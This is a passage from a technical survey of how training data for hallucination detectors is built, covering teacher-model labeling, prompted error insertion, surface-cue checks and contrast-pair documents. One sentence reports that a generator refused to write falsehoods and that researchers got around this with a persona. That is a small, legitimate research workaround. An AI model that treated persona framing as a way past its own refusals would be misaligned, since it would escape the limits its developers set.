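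To check the labels, three people with master's degrees marked 100 of the English answers. Rykov and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of characters both parties marked by the number either marked. The overlap averaged 76.8% between two annotators and was 71.0% between GPT-4o and the annotators' combined marks. GPT-4o was therefore nearly as close to the annotators as they were to each other. Rykov and colleagues did not do this check in the other 13 languages, and they acknowledge that GPT-4o is better in some languages than in others.

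The researchers also tested whether PsiloQA prepares a verifier for other datasets. They trained mmBERT, a multilingual model with 307 million parameters, on PsiloQA's English examples or on RAGTruth's question-answering part, and measured the same overlap on three other test sets:

| Test set | Trained on RAGTruth | Trained on PsiloQA (English) | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA-Bench | 14.5 | 14.3 | 14.9 |
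| HalluEntity | 28.1 | 30.8 | 25.5 |
| Mu-SHROOM (English) | 40.3 | 58.5 | 55.9 |

The only large gain is on Mu-SHROOM. PsiloQA took its answering models from Mu-SHROOM, so the verifier trained on PsiloQA had already been trained on the same models' mistakes. That verifier also had at least twice as many training examples as the one trained on RAGTruth.

This comparison leaves out RAGTruth's test set, which would have been the most useful one for RAG. PsiloQA's models hallucinated because they lacked the necessary information. A model that has the source usually makes different mistakes. For example, one RAGTruth response confused the dates for good ultrasound pictures with the dates for the best ones. A verifier trained on PsiloQA sees few mistakes of that sort. The difference also matters for verifiers trained on RAGTruth and tested on PsiloQA. LettuceDetect, one such verifier, had an overlap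 of only 43.3% on PsiloQA's English test answers, while mmBERT trained on all of PsiloQA reached 70.7%.

### Giving the teacher extra help

In PsiloQA, GPT-4o had an easier task than the verifiers trained on its labels because it could compare each answer with a correct one. The verifiers get only the passage, the question and the answer to check. The correct answer is privileged information, meaning information that is available during labeling but not afterwards. With it, a teacher can produce better labels than it could without it.

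*Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026) trains a detector on labels made by comparing answers with reference answers. The finished detector is given only a question and an answer, with no source.

Web search can also help the labeling model. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet use it to label the names, dates and citations in long answers that other models had written from memory. These labels concern whether a detail is true rather than whether it is faithful to a document. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84%. Even with search, Claude found only 81% of the errors planted in a separate test, and it also flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

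A teacher can also label claims using a shorter text than the student trains on. If the passage about the Harlow Street library came from a 40-page council report, the teacher could check the £1.4 million claim against three sentences, and the student could train on the same claim with the whole report. This is safe for claims that the passage supports, provided nothing else in the report contradicts them. It is riskier for unsupported claims, because a detail missing from the passage, such as a café, might appear on page 30.

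More reasoning sometimes makes a model's labels more accurate. In early tests for TrueTeacher, asking FLAN-PaLM to think step by step barely changed its accuracy (93.8%, compared with 93.6% without), but newer models can gain much more, as the next experiment on conflicting answers shows.

Finally, labels can be combined by vote, either from several passes by one teacher or from several teachers. *ANAH-v2* (2024) reports that combining repeated annotations from one model gave better labels than a single pass, and that a model trained on the combined labels was also stronger. Repeating the annotation removes random errors, but it can't correct a model that misunderstands a claim the same way every time.

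Using different models can help with that, but taking a plain average of their labels can make the labels worse. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) had four models mark errors in solutions to maths problems. They treated the combined marks of GPT-5 and o3 as the truth. The plain average of the four models had an F1 of 60.2, lower than o4-mini, the best of the four, usually scored alone. If only o4-mini spots an error, the average score is at most 0.25, which is below the cut-off of 0.5, so the error is missed. Giving each model a weight, learned from a small set of trusted labels, raised F1 to 78.2. Students trained on the weighted labels also did better than those trained on o4-mini's alone, and the largest student, with eight billion parameters, beat three of its four teachers.

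### Where the help runs out

A correct answer is only useful if the teacher relies on it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the reference answers to quiz questions with wrong ones. The LLM judge had to mark an answer as correct if it matched the reference, even when the reference was wrong. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. It often rejected answers that matched the reference because the reference conflicted with what it had learned in training.

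Models that reason before answering did reliably better, but bigger models did not. Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while its reasoning version fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. GPT-5 barely changed, from 97.6% to 95.3%. The drop almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues chose a replacement that the judge already treated as true, which suggests the judges understood the task but gave priority to their own knowledge.

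A faithfulness label has to ignore what the teacher model already knows. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. If a summary calls water odourless, a teacher that trusts its own knowledge will probably label it faithful. Such errors are most likely when a document is out of date or contradicts common belief.

A reference answer also covers only what the question asks. In PsiloQA, GPT-4o leaves irrelevant details unmarked if they don't contradict the passage, although the strict rule would count them as hallucinations. Summaries don't have a single correct answer, so FLAN-PaLM had no reference answer to help it label them in TrueTeacher.

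Human-labeled examples can fill this gap. FaithBench contains expert labels for summaries by ten LLMs, and the summaries were chosen because automatic detectors disagreed about them. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 56.3% on this set, barely above guessing. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports that it reached 79.5% with human-annotated examples in the prompt. But it still made many mistakes, and the examples require the expensive human labels that this method is supposed to avoid.

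### Which models should supply the outputs

Weak models make the most errors, so they produce the most hallucinated examples. T5-small produced nearly five times as many as T5-11B from the same articles. But if most hallucinated examples come from weak models, a verifier could learn to recognise clumsy writing and then miss a well-written false claim. Using models of different sizes, as TrueTeacher did, reduces this risk because each model contributes both faithful and hallucinated outputs.

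PsiloQA's answers come from 24 models, but ten of its 14 languages have only one answering model each, so the German examples, for instance, contain only one model's mistakes. In Rykov and colleagues' tests, training a verifier on all 14 languages together raised the overlap on German from 39.7% to 55.0%. They present this as transfer between languages, but some of the gain may come from training on more models' mistakes.

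Several studies have tested verifiers on outputs from models that weren't in their training data, with mixed results. Obeso and colleagues found that detectors trained on one model's answers also worked on other models' answers. In *HalluPeer* (2026), which covers errors in scientific peer reviews, changing the model that inserted the errors changed the average F1 on the main detection task by only 0.01 to 0.02. That test was fairly easy, though, because every model inserted the same types of error by the same procedure.

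Min and colleagues trained their maths detector on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. It held up well on solutions from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, but on Gemini 2.0 Flash its F1 dropped from 64.6 to 41.4. Adding Gemini's solutions and some programming examples to the training data raised this only to 42.5, so the drop evidently wasn't due only to a lack of Gemini training data, and perhaps Gemini's mistakes were harder to spot.

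TrueTeacher's verifier also did badly on summaries from newer models, with a balanced accuracy of 54.2% on FaithBench. But Bao and colleagues had used that verifier to help choose the benchmark's difficult summaries, and GPT-4o did little better with an ordinary prompt. We therefore can't tell from the low score how much of the problem comes from training on T5's mistakes.

Machine labeling makes it cheap to update the training data when a new model comes out. At GPT-5's hallucination rate, finding 1,000 hallucinations would require labeling 71,400 responses. This would cost about $600 at PsiloQA's price, compared with $119,000 for human labelers, though longer documents would raise the price. But because hallucinations are so rare, a labeling model that caught 80% of them would still be wrong about most of the responses it labeled "hallucinated" if it also flagged more than about 1% of faithful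 responses.

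## Prompting a model to write hallucinated claims

If natural hallucinations are too rare to collect, a developer can have a program or an LLM write false claims. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) explains that an inserted error is already labeled, because whoever changed the text knows which words are meant to be false. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) adds that a system in early development has made few mistakes to learn from, and that programmers routinely write artificial cases to test their software.

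### Corrupting claims by rule

The method that takes the least compute uses rules instead of an LLM. FactCC's rules swap names and numbers or negate a sentence. Rules like these could turn "The council paid two thirds of the bill" into "The charity paid two thirds of the bill", "The council paid three quarters of the bill" or "The council did not pay two thirds of the bill". The program records each change, so it can mark the false words with no extra work.

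Rules produce only the errors that someone thought to program, and the program can't detect whether a change made the text unfaithful. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) used a rule to delete or replace randomly chosen attributes in restaurant records, such as name or price range, so that an existing description of the restaurant should no longer match. They then checked every result by hand and edited the record again if the description was still faithful.

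Narrow errors can also hurt a verifier on other kinds of text, as FactCC's data did on XSum.

### Asking an LLM to insert an error

An LLM can make changes that are hard to program, such as adding a plausible detail or drawing a wrong conclusion. The basic procedure is:

1. Take a document and a claim that the document is believed to support.
2. Give both to an LLM, along with a type of error, its definition and perhaps some examples.
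3. Ask the LLM to rewrite the claim so that it contains the error but still sounds plausible.
4. Label the original claim faithful and the rewritten one hallucinated.

These are the main types of error, applied to claims about the Harlow Street library:

| Type of error | Faithful claim | Hallucinated version |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A local charity paid a third of the bill. | A local bank paid a third of the bill. |
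| Number or date | The library reopened on 3 March. | The library reopened on 13 March. |
| Relation | The library reopened after the building work. | The library reopened before the building work. |
| Negation | The council helped to pay for the work. | The council did not help to pay for the work. |
| Added detail | The work took nine months. | The work took nine months and added a children's room. |
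| Wrong inference | The council paid twice as much as the charity. | The council paid three times as much as the charity. |

*HalluVerse25* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin, 2025) applied this procedure to sentences from Wikipedia biographies in English, Arabic and Turkish. For each sentence, they picked an entity, relation or sentence-level error at random and gave GPT-4 its definition and three example pairs. Some of the resulting errors are subtle, such as a sentence about the Japanese prime minister Tojo in which the tide of the war turned "with Japan" instead of "against Japan". Others are absurd, such as a companion of Muhammad winning a Nobel Prize for Physics. A verifier can reject the Nobel claim without reading any source, so such an example teaches it little about checking claims against a source.

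### Four designs and their measured gains

HaluEval, released in 2023, is the best-known dataset of prompted hallucinations. Each item in its question-answering part has a passage, a question, a right answer and a hallucinated answer, as *CHORD* (2026) describes. ChatGPT generated candidate hallucinated answers, and a selection step then kept the best one. HaluEval also has parts for dialogue and summarisation. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 10,000 examples from each of the three parts, half of them hallucinated.

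HaluEval was built as a test, but its data can also train a verifier. Zhang and colleagues trained T5-base (223 million parameters) on HaluEval's hallucinated chatbot replies, with human-written replies as the faithful examples. They tested it on 312 replies that GPT-4 had written without being prompted to hallucinate. The trained model had a macro-F1 of 0.702, compared with 0.687 for the best method that needed no such training and 0.608 for a method that prompts GPT-4 as a judge.

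In their own design, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 play a chatbot and write 2,000 replies, instead of starting from human writing. GPT-4 then rewrote each reply twice, once to be faithful and once to be hallucinated. In one example, the listed facts include Jake Gyllenhaal as a star of the film *Zodiac*, and the hallucinated reply names Chris Hemsworth instead. The prompt didn't specify types of error. T5-base trained on these rewrites scored 0.762 on the same 312 replies, six points more than with HaluEval's data. Each score is uncertain by about five points because the test is so small, and GPT-4 also wrote the test replies, which may have favoured training data from GPT-4. On BEGIN, a second dialogue dataset with three possible labels, the gain over the best earlier synthetic data was much smaller (0.473, compared with 0.459).

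*Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the generator more guidance. A developer first describes the kinds of mistake to cover, with an example of each. For their chatbot data, Xie and colleagues chose nonsensical replies, inconsistent entities and irrelevant content. An LLM also reads the faithful replies in batches and summarises their style, including length and tone. This summary becomes a list of instructions for the generator. The generator then writes three candidates for each kind of mistake, and a judge scores them from 1 to 10 and keeps the highest-scoring one.

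A small detector trained on this data had an average F1 of 0.938, while LLMs prompted to spot the same hallucinations averaged 0.613. But the test hallucinations came from the same generator as the training data and covered the same three kinds of mistake. Three quarters of the responses in each dataset were hallucinated, so if F1 was measured on the hallucinated class, flagging every response would score 0.857. The detector's average fell to 0.846 on data from other generators. Mixing training data from several generators raised this to 0.878.

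A harder test left one kind of mistake out of the training data. On one of the three dialogue datasets, the detector's F1 on inconsistent entities fell from 0.858 to 0.451 when it was trained only on nonsensical and irrelevant replies. A verifier may therefore miss a kind of mistake that its developer forgot to include in the training data.

Kobus, Lancelot and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, built training data for a competition on marking the false words in real model answers, with test answers from Mu-SHROOM. They prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer questions using passages retrieved from Wikipedia, then insert a hallucination into each answer. This produced about 48,000 samples, 12,000 each in English, German, Spanish and French.

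Llama-3.2-3B fine-tuned on these samples had an average overlap of 0.54 with the human marks, the same as Gemini itself when prompted with examples. The small model did better than Gemini in French (0.63 vs. 0.50) but worse in Spanish (0.39 vs. 0.53). Kobus and colleagues did not test Llama-3.2-3B without the synthetic data, so how much that data helped is unknown. In English, a rule that marks every word missing from the retrieved text had an overlap of 0.36, compared with 0.55 for the fine-tuned model.

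| Design | Text the LLM changes | Errors in the test | Score after training | Best comparison without the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Human-written replies | Natural | 0.702 macro-F1 | 0.687 |
| Rewriting both ways | A chatbot's own replies | Natural | 0.762 macro-F1 | 0.687 |
| Error patterns and style matching | Replies from dialogue datasets | Prompted | 0.938 F1 | 0.613 |
| ATLANTIS | Gemini's answers | Natural | 0.54 overlap | 0.54 |

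The largest gain in the table comes from the only test on prompted errors.

### When the instruction and the label disagree

Labeling a claim by the instruction that produced it assumes that the LLM followed the instruction. Chen and colleagues call this control over label quality an illusion, because the LLM may write a faithful claim when asked for a hallucinated one, or the reverse.

An LLM may not produce a hallucination when told to. It may refuse, since safety training discourages writing falsehoods, and Xie and colleagues had to give their generator a suitable persona to get around this. It may also change the wording without making the claim unfaithful. In HalluVerse25, two native speakers per language checked every edit and removed those with no hallucination or with bad grammar. GPT-4 was told to extract five sentences from each of 324 English biographies. If it did so, and likewise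 for the other languages, 1,310 of 1,620 English edits (81%) survived the check, compared with 77% of the Arabic edits and 75% of the Turkish ones. CH-Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT to insert errors into the facts behind a conversation, but the process still needed so much human editing that they called it inefficient.

The supposedly faithful example may also contain a mistake that nobody asked for. HaluEval's design avoids checking for this by assuming that human writing is faithful. Zhang and colleagues could not assume that about a chatbot, so they examined 100 of its replies and both rewrites of each:

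| Text | Share that was faithful |
|---|---|
| Chatbot's original reply | 41% |
| Rewritten to be faithful | 51% |
| Rewritten to be hallucinated | 5% |

GPT-4 was much better at making replies unfaithful than at correcting them. When asked to make replies faithful, it fixed 11 of the 59 unfaithful ones and made one of the 41 faithful ones unfaithful. Nearly half of the "faithful" labels were therefore wrong, as were 27% of all labels across both kinds of rewrite. The annotators in this check may have been stricter than those who labeled the test set, since they judged 59% of the original replies to be hallucinated, compared with 42% in the test set.

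A detector trained on such noisy labels still had a higher macro-F1 (0.762) than one trained with the original replies as the faithful examples (0.683) or as the hallucinated examples (0.509). Better labels probably explain part of the difference. But when only one class has been rewritten, a detector can also learn to recognise rewritten text, which is useless on real replies.

### Whether prompted errors resemble natural ones

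Zhang and colleagues sorted hallucinations from four sources by the kind of change they involved. FADE is an older dataset made by altering entities in human-written replies.

| Kind of error | GPT-4's natural errors | GPT-4's rewrites | HaluEval | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an attribute to an entity | 54% | 53% | 44% | 16% |
| Adds or changes a relation | 7% | 22% | 15% | 10% |
| Adds a new entity | 5% | 16% | 37% | 68% |
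| Fits none of the categories | 31% | 5% | 2% | 4% |

GPT-4's natural errors rarely introduced a new name and more often attached an unsupported detail to something already under discussion. Errors in FADE show the opposite pattern, and those in HaluEval fall in between.

To compare the distributions, Zhang and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match:

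KL(P, Q) = Σ P(i) × log[P(i) / Q(i)]

They report 0.34 for the rewrites, 0.67 for HaluEval and 1.53 for FADE, with the synthetic errors as P and the natural ones as Q. In this direction, the measure barely rises when a synthetic dataset leaves out a common natural error. Swapping P and Q corrects for that and gives about 0.44, 0.90 and 1.16, which leaves the order unchanged.

The last row of the table is more worrying, because almost a third of the natural errors fitted none of the categories, compared with 5% or less of the synthetic ones. Zhang and colleagues drew up the categories from their own rewritten errors, which partly explains why those errors fit so well. But a developer who writes a list of errors to insert would probably miss many of the natural ones too.

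Machine translation researchers have had the same dispute. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) reports that Zhou and colleagues created synthetic hallucinations in 2021 by corrupting good sentences and having a model reconstruct them. It says Guerreiro and colleagues argued in 2023 that real translation hallucinations are fundamentally different.

### What the HaluEval gap shows

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B separately on three datasets and tested it on held-out examples from each. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval's prompted errors, but 0.671 on RAGTruth's question-answering part and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, where the errors are natural. When they plotted the examples using another model's internal representation of the text, HaluEval's hallucinated answers were separate from the faithful ones, but the natural hallucinations were mixed in with faithful answers.

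The datasets differ in other ways, though. HaluEval's passages are much shorter, it has more examples to train on, and half of its answers are hallucinated, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. Chen and colleagues report enough figures to remove the effect of the hallucination rate. The last three rows here are calculated from their precision, recall and accuracy:

| | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
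|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Prompted | Natural | Natural |
| Average source length in characters | 344 | 1,300 | 9,300 |
| Answers in the dataset | 20,000 | 5,934 | 3,224 |
| Hallucinated answers in the test | 50% | 18% | 35% |
| F1, fine-tuned model | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| F1 if half the test were hallucinated | 0.996 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Balanced accuracy, fine-tuned model | 100% | 81% | 74% |
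| Balanced accuracy, LLM judge | 82% | 83% | 77% |

The hallucination rate accounts for about a third of the F1 gap between HaluEval and RAGTruth, and about a quarter of the gap between HaluEval and TRIVIA+. Source length matters too, but it can't explain the rest, since the fine-tuned model's F1 was still only 0.725 on TRIVIA+ examples with sources under 1,000 characters.

The judge in the last row was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a fixed prompt and no training on any of the datasets. HaluEval was about as hard for it as RAGTruth. The fine-tuned model beat it by 18 points on HaluEval but had no advantage on the other two datasets. HaluEval's larger training set may have helped, but the fine-tuned model also seems to have learned something about HaluEval's answers that doesn't help with natural hallucinations.

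### Training on prompted errors and testing on natural ones

A cleaner experiment would use one set of documents and one task. Researchers would build two training sets, one with natural hallucinations and the other with an equal number of prompted ones, and include the same share of faithful claims in each. They would train a copy of the same model on each set and test both copies on natural hallucinations. Chen and colleagues leave for future work even the simpler step of training on one dataset and testing on another.

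Gekhman and colleagues' comparison of TrueTeacher with Falsesum comes close to testing this approach. But Falsesum used an older, specially trained model rather than a prompted LLM to make its alterations, and it did worse than TrueTeacher mostly because of wrong labels.

CH-Wang and colleagues collected natural and synthetic errors for the same three tasks: summarising news, replying in a conversation and describing restaurants. Llama-2-13B produced the natural errors. To create the synthetic ones, people edited the news summaries. For the other two tasks, the researchers changed the source so that an existing human-written response no longer matched it. Detectors trained on the synthetic errors generalised poorly to the natural ones.

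This result is direct evidence of a difference, but it may not fully apply to the verifiers discussed here. The detectors were probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it processes a response. A model may process its own sentences differently from human-written ones even when the mistakes are similar, so a verifier that reads only the text might be less affected.

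Other studies test on natural errors but don't train a matched verifier on natural errors for comparison. They show that training on prompted errors can work, but not how much performance is lost by using them. These studies include Zhang and colleagues' chatbot, the ATLANTIS entry and *HalluPeer*, which trained detectors on errors inserted into peer reviews from one conference. The researchers also annotated 1,161 real reviews from another conference and found 20 genuine hallucinations. *HalluPeer* reports that its Qwen3-32B detector caught all 20, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. If each review counts once, that is about 250 false alarms, so only about one flag in 14 would be right. The small sample also leaves the detector's true recall uncertain, because a detector that catches 86% of hallucinations would have a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 20.

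In *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues prompted LLMs to write truthful and hallucinated answers to quiz questions, then used another prompt to filter them. On answers that models gave when prompted normally, their detector beat a strong existing method by 6.55%. However, the detector also uses the LLM's internal activity, and it judges whether an answer is true without checking it against a source.

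Kobus and colleagues saw a sign of this mismatch when one of their models gave hallucinated words in the competition's real answers lower scores than expected. They got better results by lowering the threshold for marking a word as hallucinated. They needed a small set of human-labeled answers to find the right threshold, so a verifier trained on synthetic data may still need some real examples for adjustment.

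A compromise is to leave the errors to the model but create conditions that make them more likely. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) calls such data semi-natural and gives PsiloQA as an example, because its models answered without the passage they needed. To collect natural errors for retrieval systems, *RAGognizer* (2026) used 2,308 questions that the supplied text could not answer, along with 2,315 that it could. This approach avoids the artificial wording of inserted errors, but the labels again depend on a teacher model, and failures caused by missing evidence will be overrepresented.

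### Surface cues

A surface cue is a feature of a claim's wording that predicts its label without reference to the document. If a dataset's faithful answers look like "£1.4 million" and its hallucinated ones look like "The council contributed a total of £2.1 million towards the building work," a verifier could get nearly every label right by counting words.

HaluEval has this flaw. Its correct answers to questions are mostly short names, while ChatGPT's hallucinated answers are mostly full sentences. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that choosing the shorter answer finds the correct one 95.9% of the time, and excludes HaluEval from its tests for that reason. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports consistent length patterns across HaluEval's tasks.

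The standard check is a claim-only classifier, which trains on the claims and labels with the documents removed. If it does much better than guessing, the wording gives the labels away. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, ran this check on several datasets. One version used only the length of the answer. Another used its words and word pairs, weighted so that rarer ones count for more. HaluBench is a collection of 14,900 answers, 10,000 of which come from HaluEval. The scores are ROC-AUC, where guessing gives 50, and the last column is for the best of nine LLM judges, which did read the source:

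| Answers | Length only | Words only | LLM judge with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | 97.0 | not reported | not reported |
| HaluBench | 72.7 | 84.2 | not reported |
| HaluBench, lengths matched | 58.0 | 66.3 | 85.9 |
| RAGTruth questions | 70.2 | 72.6 | 90.9 |
| TRIVIA+ | 57.4 | 65.8 | 78.6 |

These results help explain the F1 of 0.996, since a model fine-tuned on HaluEval could come close to that score without checking any answer against its passage.

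Natural data also contains cues. Hallucinated answers in RAGTruth tend to be longer, probably because a longer answer has more chances to include an error. Writing style may also reveal which model wrote an answer, which helps predict hallucination because Llama-2-7B hallucinates far more often than GPT-4. These cues reflect real tendencies, unlike the length of HaluEval's answers, but a verifier that relies on them will still fail when a good model writes a long answer or makes a rare mistake.

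Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about natural data in *PARALLAX*. Their text-only baseline scored 98 on HaluEval but about 50 on both RAGTruth and HaluBench, so they treated those two datasets as free of the problem. However, their baseline measures how similar a hallucinated answer is to a reference answer, while Volodichev and colleagues' classifier learns from the answers and finds cues in both datasets. *PARALLAX* also describes HaluBench as freely generated, although two thirds of it comes from HaluEval.

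A claim-only classifier can't find every shortcut. Since 68% of FADE's errors add a new entity, a verifier could do well on FADE by flagging any name that doesn't appear in the document, without checking what the document means. A claim-only classifier would miss this shortcut because it doesn't see the document. A word-matching rule like the one Kobus and colleagues tried is a useful second check. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends comparing every detector with naive classifiers and testing it on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

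### Removing the cues

The simplest remedy is to discard examples until the cue disappears. Volodichev and colleagues kept equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated HaluEval answers at every length. Within HaluEval, length then no longer predicted whether an answer was hallucinated, and the word-based score on HaluBench fell from 84.2 to 66.3. But the matching left only 1,108 of the 10,000 HaluEval answers. They wanted a fairer benchmark and didn't test whether the matched data trains a better verifier for natural errors.

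Style instructions keep all the data but remove less of the cue. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the instructions brought hallucinated replies 7% to 12% closer to faithful ones on an average of three measures of textual distance. Detectors trained with style matching had an average F1 of 0.938, compared with 0.930 without it. Leaving out the descriptions of the kinds of error lowered the score much more, to 0.856. All these tests used hallucinations generated with both techniques, so the effect on detecting natural errors may be different.

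Having the same model write both versions removes the difference between human and machine writing. In support of this, Zhang and colleagues found that their detector got worse when they replaced either set of rewrites with the original replies. GPT-4 could still leave traces of the instruction, such as more cautious wording in its faithful replies, and the experiment didn't include a claim-only test.

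Another option is to change only one fact, so that the two versions share nearly all their words. Each item in FACTOR, a set of benchmarks built this way, has one true completion and three false ones. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* reports that choosing the shortest completion finds the true one at most 5.1% of the time. That rules out the HaluEval shortcut, but random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Unless ties explain the low score, the true completion is the shortest less often than chance would predict, which is itself a cue. Length also differs in HalluVerse25, where edited sentences were 4% to 10% longer on average than the originals, depending on the language.

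Changing the document removes cues in the claim more completely. If "The work took nine months" appears once with the original library document and once with a copy that says "two years", the claim is the same in both examples and only the label changes, so a classifier that sees only the claim has nothing to learn. CH-Wang and colleagues did this in two of their three tasks and still found poor transfer to natural errors, so surface cues in the claim can't fully explain the poor transfer, at least for probes. The altered document could also contain cues, such as a sentence that contradicts the next one. MiniCheck avoids editing an existing document by having an LLM write one to fit the claim, and compares the result with simpler synthetic data.

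## Building examples whose labels follow from how they were made

A developer who decides what evidence goes into a document can know in advance whether it supports a claim, while a teacher model that labels the claim has to search the whole document for evidence. For example, if a claim needs two sentences to support it and the document contains only one of them, the claim is unsupported.

*MiniCheck* applies this idea both by generating documents to fit a given claim and by generating claims about a given document. Both methods target the weaknesses of entailment data described earlier, because the claims contain several facts and the evidence for them is spread over several sentences.

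### From a claim to a document

The claim-to-document method starts with about 400 claims from Wikipedia and has five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact together but not separately.
3. GPT-4 writes a news-style paragraph that includes all of these sentences but doesn't state any conclusion that follows from them.
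4. GPT-4 writes another paragraph from the same list with one sentence left out, and repeats this for every sentence.
5. GPT-3.5 merges every possible combination of the facts into a subclaim, and a program pairs the subclaims with the documents.

The prompt for step 2 includes the fact that about 1,000 fans fainted at a concert. One sentence gives the attendance as 20,000, and the other reports that about 5% of the audience needed medical attention for fainting.

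Take the claim "The library reopened in March, and the council paid £1.4 million towards the work." It contains two facts, so GPT-4 writes four sentences:

| Fact | One sentence | Its partner |
|---|---|---|
| The council paid £1.4 million. | A1: The building work cost £2.1 million. | A2: The council paid two thirds of the cost. |
| The library reopened in March. | B1: The work began at the start of June. | B2: The library reopened nine months after the work began. |

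The two facts give three subclaims, namely each fact alone and both together. There are five documents, one with all four sentences and four with a sentence missing. That makes 15 pairs:

| Document | "The council paid £1.4 million" | "The library reopened in March" | Both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Without A1 | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
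| Without A2 | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Without B1 | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Without B2 | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

Seven pairs are supported and eight are not. In general, a claim with n facts gives 2ⁿ − 1 subclaims and 2n + 1 documents, so three facts give 49 pairs and four give 135.

These totals assume that every removal works, but many don't. GPT-4 therefore checks whether the remaining sentence of the pair and the other facts in the claim still imply the fact. For the document without A1, it would read "The council paid two thirds of the cost" and "The library reopened in March." This is easier than judging whether a whole document supports the claim, so GPT-4 should make fewer mistakes.

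GPT-4 also checked the earlier steps and found that 6% of the sentence pairs didn't support their fact and 5% of the full documents failed. But 53% of the documents with a sentence removed still supported the claim, so the researchers discarded them. With that rejection rate, a two-fact claim gives about nine pairs instead of 15, and 44% of those nine are unsupported. For a three-fact claim, the share is 42%, the same as in the finished dataset.

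### What opposite labels teach

In the library example, the claim about £1.4 million appears with five documents on the same subject. The label for each pair depends on whether the document contains both the cost and the council's share. As with the edited library document in the previous section, a model can't infer the label from the claim alone. Counting shared words won't help much either, because all five documents share most of their vocabulary with the claim. To label these pairs correctly, the model has to find both pieces of evidence and combine them.

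Each document also appears with several subclaims. The document without A1 supports the March reopening but not the council's payment, so a model can't rely on a general impression that the document matches the claim. The model also has to reject the combined claim because of one missing fact, as in the earlier airline example.

Researchers call such examples contrast pairs, and they used them before LLMs could write the documents. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) drew them from Wikipedia revisions, where an edit can turn a sentence that supports a claim into one that contradicts it. Training on these pairs made verifiers more sensitive to small changes in the evidence. Researchers still use the dataset for difficult tests. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), for example, extracted 5,227 pairs from it in which the same claim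 has opposite labels only because a number in the evidence changed. But the evidence for each claim in the dataset is a single sentence, with a median length of 26 words, so training on it can't teach a verifier to combine sentences.

It also matters what a document contains when the evidence is missing. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained copies of one verifier on scientific claims and varied only the evidence in the examples labeled "not enough information". They tested the copies on 54 examples in which the evidence was on topic but insufficient, as human annotators had confirmed:

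| Evidence in the "not enough information" training examples | Insufficient evidence recognised in the test |
|---|---|
| A placeholder instead of evidence | 0% |
| An unrelated passage | 22% |
| A passage that shares many words with the claim | 69% |
| A mixture of five kinds | 92% |

The verifier trained on placeholders recognised other placeholders perfectly, so testing it only on placeholders would have hidden the problem. Training on poor examples can also harm a model that already works. Qwen2.5-7B recognised 96% of the 54 examples before fine-tuning and 1% after training on placeholders. These results favour MiniCheck's approach, in which the incomplete documents stay on topic.

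Some surface cues remain. In the library table, the combined claim is unsupported with four of the five documents, but each single fact is unsupported with only two. Someone who labeled every combined claim "unsupported" and every single fact "supported" would get ten of the 15 pairs right without reading a document. Like the length of RAGTruth's answers, this cue reflects a real tendency, but a verifier that relied on it would too often label long sentences unsupported. Document length is a weaker cue, with a median of 182 words for supported examples and 171 for unsupported ones.

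### From a document to a claim

Paragraphs that GPT-4 writes from a list of facts may not resemble real sources. The document-to-claim method therefore uses about 300 news articles of roughly 500 words each:

1. A program divides the article into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarises each chunk in a sentence of up to 15 words.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each summary into facts and merges them into subclaims, as before.
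3. A program deletes one sentence from the chunk, and GPT-4 checks whether the rest still supports each fact. This is repeated for every sentence.
4. GPT-4 also checks each fact against the other two chunks of the article.
5. A subclaim counts as supported if all its facts pass, and as unsupported if any of them fails.

These labels depend more on the teacher than the claim-to-document labels do, because GPT-4 judges the shortened text. Its task is still easier than labeling a whole claim against a whole article, since the text is about 160 words long, GPT-4 considers one fact at a time, and a fixed rule combines the answers.

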